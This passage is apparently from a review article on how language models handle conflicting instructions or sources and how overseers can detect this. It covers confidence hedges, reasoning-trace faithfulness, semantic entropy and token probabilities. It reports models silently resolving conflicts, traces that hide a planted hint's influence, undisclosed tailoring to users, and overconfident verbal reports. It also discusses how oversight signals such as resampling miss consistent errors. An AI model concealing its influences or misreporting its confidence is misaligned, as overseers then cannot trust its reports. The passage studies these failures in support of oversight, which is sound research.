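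The judge also placed each answer on a five-point scale between the two roles, and 35% of the 4,348 compromises leaned towards one role. In the buyer-seller pair, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer and 7% towards the seller. For the analyst-explainer pair, Lee and colleagues partly checked the judge's placements by counting digits. Many answers given under both roles contained far fewer numbers than answers given under the analyst role alone, which fits the judge's finding that these compromises often leaned towards plain language.

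When the prompt listed the roles as two distinct personas, the models more often answered from each in turn. When it merged the descriptions without naming the roles, one role dominated the answer more often. The average lean toward one role changed much less, so a developer who rewrites the prompt to get answers that present both views may still get answers that favor one.

Some of these figures are uncertain because they rely on a judge model. A second judge, GLM-5.2, gave similar shares for dominance, compromise and separation, but placed 54% of its compromises off the midpoint, compared with 35% for the first judge. It is fairly safe to say that many compromises lean toward one side, but the exact share is unclear. Lee and colleagues report that the labels for acknowledgement also depended more on the judge.

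The gap between 72% and 22% is probably overstated as well, because the two figures were measured by different standards. In the direct checks, the judge counted any answer that described the roles as in tension. The 22% includes only answers stating that the roles could not both be satisfied. Counting mentions of tension in the tasks too would raise the 22% to 58%. The prompts also told the models to reply in the first person as the combined character, which may have discouraged them from commenting on their instructions. The study covers only small and mid-sized models, answering one question at a time in English.

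### Detecting a conflict on request and mentioning it unasked

*ConInstruct* tested stronger models and found a larger gap between detecting conflicts and telling the user about them. It started with 100 detailed instructions for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, and added constraints that contradicted the existing ones. When the models were asked whether an instruction contained conflicting constraints, DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 91.5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3 and GPT-4o 84.9. In a separate test, the models were asked only to carry out the instructions. With one or two conflicts present, GPT-4o replied without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned conflicts most often, but in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36%, and explained the conflict and resolved it itself in 9%.

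The detection scores are less impressive than they look. Half the instructions in most of the test sets contained a conflict, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 66.7. A model that found all 100 conflicts in a set but also reported conflicts in 26 of the 100 conflict-free instructions would score 88.5, which is Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score on five of the nine types of conflict. False alarms may therefore explain much of the gap between Claude's score and a perfect one.

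Developers run into a practical problem when they try to make a model disclose conflicts between instructions. He et al. added a prompt telling four models to check for conflicts first and to ask for clarification if they found any. The table shows how often the models asked for clarification.

| Model | One real conflict, no added prompt | One real conflict, added prompt | No conflict, added prompt |
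|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

If one instruction in ten contained a conflict, GPT-4o would produce 96 useful questions and 360 needless ones per 1,000 instructions. Users would probably soon stop reading the questions carefully, and a developer might remove the prompt.

Agents disclose even less, partly because they often act without writing anything to the user. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested conflicts between a user's preferences, stored in the agent's memory, and written procedures the agent had to follow. The agents named the conflict in 5.1% of 1,383 runs, stopped to ask in 5.9%, and disclosed nothing in 89.0%. In 887 runs the agent resolved the conflict by calling a tool, and 98.8% of those runs contained no accompanying text. An instruction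 meant to help the agents resolve conflicts made them more compliant but reduced disclosure.

A few runs show that an agent can disclose a conflict without interrupting its work. In one, the agent produced output in the data format that its procedure required, then noted that the user preferred plain language and added a one-line explanation.

The gap between detection and disclosure in *ConInstruct* may arise, as in *Silent Arbitration*, because asking about conflicts prompts the model to compare the constraints. The detection prompt specifies what to look for and requires an explanation before the verdict, so the model can make the comparison as it writes. An ordinary request for an email doesn't require this comparison, so the model could write five sentences to satisfy the first length constraint without relating it to the second.

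There is some evidence that models compare instructions without being asked to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged conflicts in 32% of its answers when an instruction contained one or two, and in 64% when it contained five or six. The increase suggests that it missed many conflicts when there were only one or two. If it had always noticed them and stayed silent in a fixed share of answers, the rate would not have risen. But it may also be more likely to mention the conflicts it notices when there are more of them.

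Qwen2.5-32B is harder to interpret. When asked about conflicts, it identified nearly every instruction that contained more than two, but it almost never mentioned them while carrying out the instructions. Its answers would look the same whether it detected the conflicts each time without reporting them or compared the constraints only when asked. Asking the model afterwards whether it had noticed a conflict wouldn't settle the matter, because that question could also prompt the comparison.

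To separate these explanations, researchers need evidence gathered during the task, before anyone mentions a conflict. They can record the model's activations while it answers and compare them with activations from similar prompts whose instructions agree. This approach is related to the work on role conflicts in *Who is In Charge?* (2025).

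## Hedges, stated confidence and reasoning traces

Most users see one answer and never see the activations behind it, but the text may still contain signs of a conflict. A model that read 1931 in one document and 1934 in the other might write that the bridge "probably" opened in 1931, or put its confidence at 60%. A reasoning model might mention 1934 in its reasoning trace, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, which some systems show to users. Such signs help an overseer only if the wording depends on the same things as the answer.

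### Matching the model or matching the facts

Ordinary calibration compares confidence with accuracy: 60% of the answers that a model gives with 60% confidence should be right. Faithful calibration compares the confidence expressed in an answer's wording with the model's own confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers often estimate the model's own confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree.

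The usual measure of ordinary calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ with similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big|$$

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines a score for the faithfulness of a single response:

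$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \big|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\big|$$

The sum runs over the claims $A$ in the response. $\text{dec}(A)$ is how decisive the wording is, from 0 to 1, and $\text{conf}(A)$ is the model's own confidence in the claim. In the bridge example, the model gives 1931 in 55% of runs, so the flat statement "The bridge opened in 1931" scores $1 - |1 - 0.55| = 0.55$. If "probably" has a decisiveness of 0.6, adding it raises the score to 0.95. Needless hedges lower the score just as missing ones do.

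A model can be faithful but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose one model answers ten questions without hedging, would repeat every answer, and gets six right. Its faithfulness is a perfect 1.0, but its calibration error is 0.4. A second model adds "I'm 60% sure" to all ten answers. It would always repeat five of them, and all five are right. It would repeat each of the other five 20% of the time, and one of those is right. Its calibration error is zero because six right answers out of ten match the stated 60%. But each statement is 0.4 away from the model's own confidence, so its faithfulness is 0.6, and a reader couldn't tell from the identical hedges which answers to check.

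Even a hedge that accurately reflected a model's uncertainty would not disclose a conflict. A model could write "Probably 1931" because two documents contradict each other or because its only source is an illegible register. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model has to identify why it is uncertain before it can word a hedge properly, because an ambiguous question and a gap in its knowledge call for different hedges.

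### How closely the words follow the model

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, they compared this rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. The correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Adding approving or critical remarks to the prompt raised the ratings without bringing them closer to the probabilities.

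Smaller models without assistant training mostly gave ratings of 8 or 10, and the larger assistant models often gave their chosen option a probability near 1. Two quantities can't correlate strongly if one of them hardly varies, so the low correlation doesn't mean that the ratings were random. The researchers also point out that the probabilities are imperfect measures of uncertainty.

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence, estimated from repeated samples, over the sentences where the hedge appeared. They used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 within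 a dataset and 0.26 across datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with average errors of 0.08 and 0.12.

The models' hedges seemed to rank consistently across datasets, but much of this consistency came from counting "no hedge" as an option. Without it, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So whether a model hedges at all appears more informative than which hedge it uses. However, Liu and Cohan had told the models to hedge when uncertain, and a model without that instruction may rarely hedge. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a Columbia Journalism Review test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its responses.

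Readers also misjudge how confident a model is. Studies reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues found that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, the readers mostly trusted the models too much.

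Another 179 people saw explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, at three lengths. They took the hedges into account, but they also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text did not help them spot wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the trials in which the hedge matched the model's probability, and found that readers were noticeably better at judging the answers in those trials. This suggests that people can use a well-chosen hedge, although selecting trials afterwards is weaker evidence than showing people matched hedges throughout. The result also doesn't show that a model would choose such hedges itself, because the experimenters dictated them.

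### Where the doubt gets lost

A model's stated confidence can be almost useless even when its activations contain better information. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B trivia questions and had it state a confidence percentage for each answer. The model reported near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and its percentages separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.554, close to guessing. The best of several simple classifiers trained on its activations reached 0.837.

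Training is a likely cause of models' overconfidence. Yona and colleagues point to growing evidence that models have well-calibrated uncertainty after pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, and that later training as assistants makes them overconfident. Adding "I'm not sure" doesn't increase the reward if it depends only on whether the final answer is right, and lowers it if the people who rate the answers prefer decisive ones.

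The results from Zhang's group fit this account. The average calibration error of stated confidence was 0.287 for the assistant models and 0.191 for the versions without that training. But the comparison reflects every difference between the two versions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The assistant models' token probabilities were also often close to 1, which suggests that some of the doubt was already missing before the model stated its confidence.

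Experiments on activations have located where a model's stated confidence comes from. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model computes this rating only when it must write it, or already while it processes the answer. They had Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in answers it had given earlier, then copied the activations at the line break right after one answer to the same position after another. When the first answer had a low rating and the second a high one, the second answer's rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had less effect.

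This effect peaked around layer 26, while the same swap at the position just before the rating worked only in later layers. The information therefore seems to form while the model processes the answer and move to the rating afterwards. This information also explained differences between ratings that token probabilities did not. A stated percentage can thus reflect a real evaluation of the answer, at least in this model when the written reasoning trace is suppressed, as it was in the main experiments.

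In smaller models, later components inflate stated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They then replaced confident wrong answers with the true ones, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Where this sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings over low ones, they traced the components responsible, which were mainly in the middle and late layers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

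Shifting the activations of ten such components cut Qwen's calibration error on one dataset from 0.492 to 0.111. The ratings may not have become more informative, though, because a model that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure would have a calibration error of zero.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen-2.5-7B, the direction in the activations that predicts accuracy is almost at right angles to the one that predicts stated confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the result for Gemma 3 27B, whose ratings were fairly informative (AUROC 0.71). The models and prompts differ, and the share of internal information expressed in the wording probably does too.

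### Training a model to report doubt

Further training can teach a model to express some of the doubt its answers leave out. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) collect a model's repeated answers, add hedges that match how much the answers vary, and train the model on the hedged answers. The method aims for faithful calibration without changing the answers themselves.

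Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, aim at ordinary calibration instead, with a reward that depends on the stated confidence $p$. A correct answer earns $2p - p^2$, and a wrong one loses $p^2$. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2$$

which is highest when $p = q$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 90% earns 0.27 on average, while stating 60% earns 0.36. Training with this reward cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

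The same researchers also trained a model to write an explicit uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning. A correct answer earned a reward of 5.0 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned -2.0 without it and 0 with it. They combined the marker with a small classifier on the activations to decide when the system should look up more information. On a development set, the combination flagged 88.2% of wrong answers, up from 15.1% before training. The marker alone caught a smaller share, appearing with 58.7% of wrong answers across six datasets, up from 38.0%.

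Under these rewards, a model that picks the right date despite a contradictory document scores highest if it leaves the marker out. The training therefore favours resolving conflicts without mentioning them whenever the model is likely to be right, even though a user might still want to know that the documents conflicted.

The choice of training examples can also affect whether the training helps. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli first trained Gemma 3 4B only on questions it usually got right. Almost every example therefore paired an answer with high confidence, and the AUROC of the stated percentages fell from 0.554 to 0.509. A second attempt, which was not in the plan, included the questions the model usually got wrong, and the AUROC was 0.774. But accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points, and the model almost always stated either 5% or 95%.

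*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related problem with training by rewards. A model that nearly always states high confidence seldom states low confidence, so the training has few chances to reward it. The paper proposes first training the model on examples with more varied confidence.

### Hints that the experimenter plants

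A reasoning trace can explain more about where a doubt came from than a percentage can. To test whether traces include what influenced the answer, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts their finding that models often follow such a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

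A misleading hint creates a small context-memory conflict. *CRoS* (2026) describes a test that takes questions the model answers correctly on its own and adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Among the cases in which the model switches to that answer, the score is the share in which the trace acknowledges the hint's influence. If the model switches on 40 out of 200 questions and acknowledges the hint in 10 of those traces, the score is 25%. The score leaves out the other 160 questions, so it misses any conflicts in which the model weighed the hint and rejected it.

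Anthropic ran the test in 2025 on two reasoning models, with some hints pointing to right answers and others to wrong ones. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Those figures don't distinguish what the trace mentions from what the final answer mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined the two separately in 12 open reasoning models, using six types of hint. The models followed a misleading hint in 10,506 cases, and Young searched the trace and the final answer for keywords related to the hint.

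| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases with keywords only in the trace was 93.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, which had no keywords in any of its 819 answers, and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. The share also varied with the type of hint. It was 72.2% when models followed an earlier answer that the prompt attributed to them, whereas 58.8% of cases had keywords in both the trace and the answer when models followed a professor's opinion.

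Searching for keywords is a lenient test of whether a trace discloses a hint's influence. Words on Young's lists, such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern", can appear in a long trace for reasons unrelated to the hint, and a trace can mention a professor without attributing the answer to the professor's opinion. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study that used a language model as the judge, only 53.9% of the traces that followed a professor's opinion counted as faithful, although the keyword search had found no mention at all in just 2.4% of such cases. It is fairly clear that traces reveal more than final answers, but unclear how often they disclose the hint's influence.

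Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in FACE-Eval, an evaluation whose hints are closer to those an agent would meet. The model learns a user's leanings before it answers a question, for instance one about a county's vote on resettling refugees. The leanings appear in the user's message or in a tool's output, either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw emails and notes. A trace passes only if the model states in it that it has decided to tailor the answer to the user.

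All 15 open models stated that decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. This matters for conflicts between documents because an agent usually gets its documents from tools. Telling models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in silent tailoring between user messages and tool output in seven models and widened it in four. In most of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent tailoring became more common for user messages.

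Some answers that don't admit to being influenced may not have been influenced. Only 43% to 58% of the scored answers took the user's side, depending on the condition, and a model can take that side for its own reasons. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by keeping only cases in which the model had not taken a firm position without the information. They also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. Letting it read the reasoning trace as well as the prompt and answer raised its AUROC by at most 0.019, to between 0.71 and 0.73.

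### What a trace can reveal about a conflict

Suppose the trace for the bridge question includes the date 1931 from Document A, the date 1934 from Document B, and the explanation that A is preferred because it is an official record. The model produced its answer from text that included both dates, and an overseer can check them against the documents. A user who sees only "The bridge opened in 1931" would not learn that the documents conflict.

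The reason a model states may not be why it chose its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so the remark about official records could be an afterthought. It also cites findings that traces are more reliable when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer. If so, a trace is probably more informative about the *Lusitania* passages, where the contradiction appears only after some arithmetic, than about passages that plainly state two conflicting years.

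A trace that mentions only 1931 is much weaker evidence because, like a one-sided answer, it doesn't show whether 1934 had any influence. An experimenter who plants a hint can detect its influence by running the question again without it, but an overseer with a single transcript has no second run to compare. Many commercial systems also show only a summary of the trace, so the overseer may not see a conflict even if the model wrote it down.

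## Disagreement among repeated answers

Suppose an overseer runs the bridge prompt ten times and gets 1931 six times and 1934 four times. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty that quantifies this kind of disagreement. Researchers mostly use it to predict which answers are wrong, so most of the evidence about it concerns errors rather than conflicts.

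### From answers to a score

The researcher samples several answers to one prompt at a temperature above zero, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. In an example from Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, a very small model answered a multiple-choice question five times and gave D, A, B, D and C. The share of D is 0.4 and the other three letters have 0.2 each, so

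$$H = 0.4 \times 1.32 + 3 \times (0.2 \times 2.32) = 1.92 \text{ bits}$$

The entropy of five answers ranges from zero, when all are identical, to $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, when all are different. Because this maximum grows with the number of samples $k$, *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by $\log k$, which gives a score from 0 to 1. The example scores 0.83.

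(Mudgal also reports that the model gave D with a token entropy of zero, meaning that it was almost certain of that letter. This is hard to reconcile with the samples, because a model that certain would almost never give four different letters in five tries. The two measurements may have used different settings.)

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They were looking for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run, as when a model names a different mutation each time it is asked what the drug sotorasib targets. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790 over six models and five sets of questions, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over the exact wording. But they withheld the passages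 that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes with them. The result therefore concerns what models can recall and provides little evidence about how they handle contradictory documents.

### Temperature, sample size and equal meaning

The same model, given the same documents, can get quite different entropy scores depending on the sampling temperature the researcher chooses. In the bridge example, with probabilities of 0.55 for 1931 and 0.40 for 1934, the expected entropy is about 1.2 bits at a temperature of 1, about 1.0 at 0.5, and about 0.2 at 0.1. *HACK* (2025) reports this effect in Mistral models, where even more wrong answers looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

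According to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), researchers typically draw five or ten samples. That is enough when the competing answer has a probability of 0.40, but not when one document dominates. If the answer 1934 has a probability of only 0.03, ten samples at a temperature of 1 include it about 26% of the time, and fifty samples about 78%. At a temperature of 0.5, ten samples include it about 1% of the time.

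The test for equal meaning matters just as much. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. GPT-3.5 judged this. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes gave 1 October 1998 and sometimes only 1998. The method put these answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although the answers were compatible.

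A looser test can make the opposite mistake and group answers that conflict. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) converts each answer into a vector and groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1934" differ by one digit, so they might well be grouped together, and the score would not reflect the conflict. Another method, kernel language entropy, uses degrees of similarity instead of separate groups.

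Some questions also have several good answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) gives the example of asking for one reason South Carolina gave for seceding from the Union. Six of the nine sampled answers referred to slavery and three to states' rights. The entropy was high, but the answers need not conflict, because the question asked for only one of several possible reasons.

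### Changing the prompt instead of repeating it

Repeating a prompt changes only the random draw. An overseer can learn more by rewording the question, or by taking a document away.

Rewording the question is the more natural test for an intra-memory conflict. If a model always answers 1931 to one phrasing and 1934 to another, the entropy is zero for each phrasing, but one bit if the researcher pools equal numbers of answers to both. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method in this way, as a form of cross-examination. But Fouilhé and colleagues found that wording itself has large effects, so different answers to two phrasings don't establish that the weights support both answers equally well.

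Removing a document tests whether the answer depends on it. Suppose the model answers 1931 in all ten samples when it has both documents, but 1934 when the overseer removes Document A. The first answer depended on Document A, and the rest of the prompt supported a different one. Removing Document B would leave the answer at 1931 and would not reveal the conflict. The test also fails if two documents give 1931, because removing either one leaves the other in place. *CoCoA* (2025) makes a similar comparison for conflicts between the context and the model's memory, by measuring how much the model's token probabilities change when the context is added.

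### Facts that change and facts that people dispute

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) used semantic entropy to measure intra-memory conflict. They reasoned that if a fact changes over time or is disputed, the training data will contain several versions of it and the model's weights should support several answers. They couldn't check the training data, so they relied on edit histories. They called a fact temporal if editors had changed it more than once in Wikidata, a public database, and static if they never had. They took disputable facts from controversial Wikipedia articles in which editors had reversed each other's changes.

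Three models with about seven billion parameters each answered every question ten times without a document and ten times with a Wikipedia passage that gave either the original answer or a competing one. The table shows how often a model adopted the passage's answer after giving a different answer without it.

| Model | Static facts | Temporal facts | Disputable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
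| Mistral | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% |

Documents were therefore least persuasive on facts that change over time, where people need them most. This is surprising because one might expect a model with several weakly supported answers to be easier to sway.

Semantic entropy did not predict which answers would shift. For Llama-2 on temporal facts, its correlation with the size of the shift was 0.003, compared with -0.27 for the number of edits. The number of edits was also a weak predictor, since a statistical model combining it with popularity and entropy explained only about 14% of the variation.

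It is also doubtful that the entropy scores measured conflict. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that models show more intra-memory conflict on changing and disputed facts, but the average scores without a document are mixed. Temporal and disputable facts each scored higher than static ones in two of the three models. The models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly without a document, so much of the variation may come from missing knowledge. Answer length also affects the score, because the formula averages the negative log-probabilities of the groups and long answers have low probabilities. An answer can therefore score highly even if all ten samples agree. Marjanović and colleagues acknowledge that factors other than conflict probably affect the score.

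### Errors that never vary

A model can also be wrong in the same way every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took wrong answers that models gave at a temperature of zero and drew 15 more samples for each question at 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the original answer. For each model, they built two test sets of equal size, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only errors that varied across samples.

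For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.882 on errors that varied across repeated answers and 0.461 on self-consistent errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. Other detectors, including ones based on token probabilities and on activations, also did worse on self-consistent errors, but their performance dropped less.

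Much of this gap follows from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors that don't vary and then tested a detector that measures variation. The detector can even do worse than guessing, because correct answers sometimes vary a little and so can get higher entropy than the selected errors.

The more important question is how common such errors are. Tan and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Resampling therefore misses a growing share of the errors that remain. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, report that in some datasets nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 showed high agreement among 50 samples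 on 77% of the entries for a set of graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. (The runs came from students on a graduate course who didn't record the exact model versions, so the 48% is approximate.)

A second model can catch some of these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. But a disagreement between two models doesn't show that either one contains a conflict, because each may have learned a single answer from different text. Likewise, a model that makes a self-consistent error may have learned only the wrong answer.

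Systems that use repeated sampling can also hide the disagreements they find. Many systems sample several answers and return the most common one, a technique known as self-consistency. If six samples give 1931 and four give 1934, the user sees only 1931, even though the system had direct evidence of the other date. The system could report the split with almost no extra computation.

The majority can be wrong as well. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on 198 difficult science problems. Voting raised their overall accuracy slightly, but lowered it on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for the other. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.5, a single sample is right 30% of the time, while a vote over many samples is almost never right.

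### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether a written reasoning trace reduces this variation. The main experiment used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a trace, so the two modes could be compared with identical weights. Each model answered five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with eight answers per question in each mode.

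Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If four wrong answers are 12, 12, 12 and 15, three of the six possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.5. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On the graduate-level science questions, for example, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 in the smaller model.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the errors that remained might have come from harder problems. To check this, Althoubi kept only the problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Enough problems remained for nine comparisons, and the probability rose in all nine. Several used fewer than 30 problems, so the consistent direction is better evidence than the size of any one difference.

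The experiment used the same weights in both modes, so it shows the effect of writing a trace, not of training a model to reason. Althoubi cites work by Saha and colleagues in which reinforcement learning reduced the variety of reasoning steps a model explored. That is more direct evidence about training, but it concerns the steps and not the final answers.

With reasoning, users would see fewer errors but would find the remaining ones only somewhat harder to detect by resampling. On the four question sets other than the main mathematics set, agreement among the smaller model's samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without it. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average.

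*Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that samples with the same wrong answer mostly share the same reasoning error. None of its questions came with contradictory documents, but a similar pattern might appear when documents conflict. Ten traces that end in 1931 could all use the same rule for choosing between the documents.

### Training a model to vary its answers

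Li and colleagues tried to make repeated errors easier to detect by training the model further. In a pilot test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had given ten identical responses for about 12% of its wrong answers. They trained models on questions paired with several correct answers that had the same meaning but different wording. Another version of the training favoured a varied set of wordings over a repetitive one. Both teach the model to vary its phrasing, in the hope that the meaning will also vary when the answer is wrong.

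The training helped to some extent. With the threshold set to pass 80% of correct answers, the share of wrong answers that also passed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on a set of real search queries. Raising the temperature was less reliable. When Li and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.2 and drew 12 samples from the original models, the AUROC rose in four of nine combinations of model and dataset and fell in the other five. However, training on varied answers reduced Llama's accuracy on trivia questions from 69.3% to 60.8%, although ordinary training on single answers reduced it even more.

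It's less clear whether the new variation reveals competing answers that the model already had. One question asked what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50 (correct answer: white). Before training, the model answered "Orange" all nine times. Afterwards its answers included silver and blue, deep blue, black and gold, and crimson and gold. Orange disappeared and no answer was simply white, though both colours should have appeared repeatedly if training had uncovered a suppressed conflict between them. Most of this variation therefore looks new.

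The new variation can still be informative. When the correct answer to another question was water, the trained model phrased it in many ways but mostly kept the meaning. Training may therefore make weakly supported answers vary more in meaning than well-supported ones, which would help detect errors without identifying any particular competing answer.

Li and colleagues also used the trained models' entropy to predict the original models' errors. The AUROC ranged from 0.616 to 0.768. In five of the nine combinations, it was lower than the AUROC for the original model's own entropy, so the trained model's entropy does not reliably predict the original model's errors.

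A better test would plant conflicts in the documents. If one document gives 1931 and another gives 1934, a method that reveals the conflict should produce mainly those two years, and only one year when the documents agree. A method that creates variation of its own would also produce years that appear in neither document.

### What identical answers rule out

If a model gives the same answer ten times, we can say with 95% confidence that all other answers together have a probability below about 26% for that prompt and temperature. Fifty identical answers lower that limit to about 6%.

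A model can give the same answer fifty times even when the documents directly contradict each other. Its answers will have zero entropy on every contradictory pair if it always copies the first date in the prompt, or if it always prefers an official record. Swapping the documents would expose only the first habit. To expose the second, the overseer would have to remove the official record and see whether the answer changes. So agreement is evidence only that the model settles the question consistently.

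An intra-memory conflict is harder to test because there is no document to swap or remove. The overseer can reword the question, but if the weights make 1931 likely enough, every version will get the same answer.

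## Token probabilities and the logit lens

Repeated sampling can miss a rival answer that the model rarely gives, but the token probabilities show it in a single run. An observer with access to the activations can also use the logit lens to get similar probabilities from earlier layers.

### Entropy and margin

Token entropy uses the same formula as semantic entropy, but applies it to the probabilities of the possible next tokens instead of to groups of answers. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. If the model assigns 0.55 to 1931, 0.40 to 1934 and 0.05 to one other year, the entropy is 1.22 bits and the margin is 0.15.

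Entropy can be high even when the margin is large. If 1931 has a probability of 0.50 and fifty other years have 0.01 each, the entropy is 3.8 bits and the margin is 0.49. That looks more like ignorance than conflict. A small margin is closer to what "conflict" means here, although an illegible register can produce one too.

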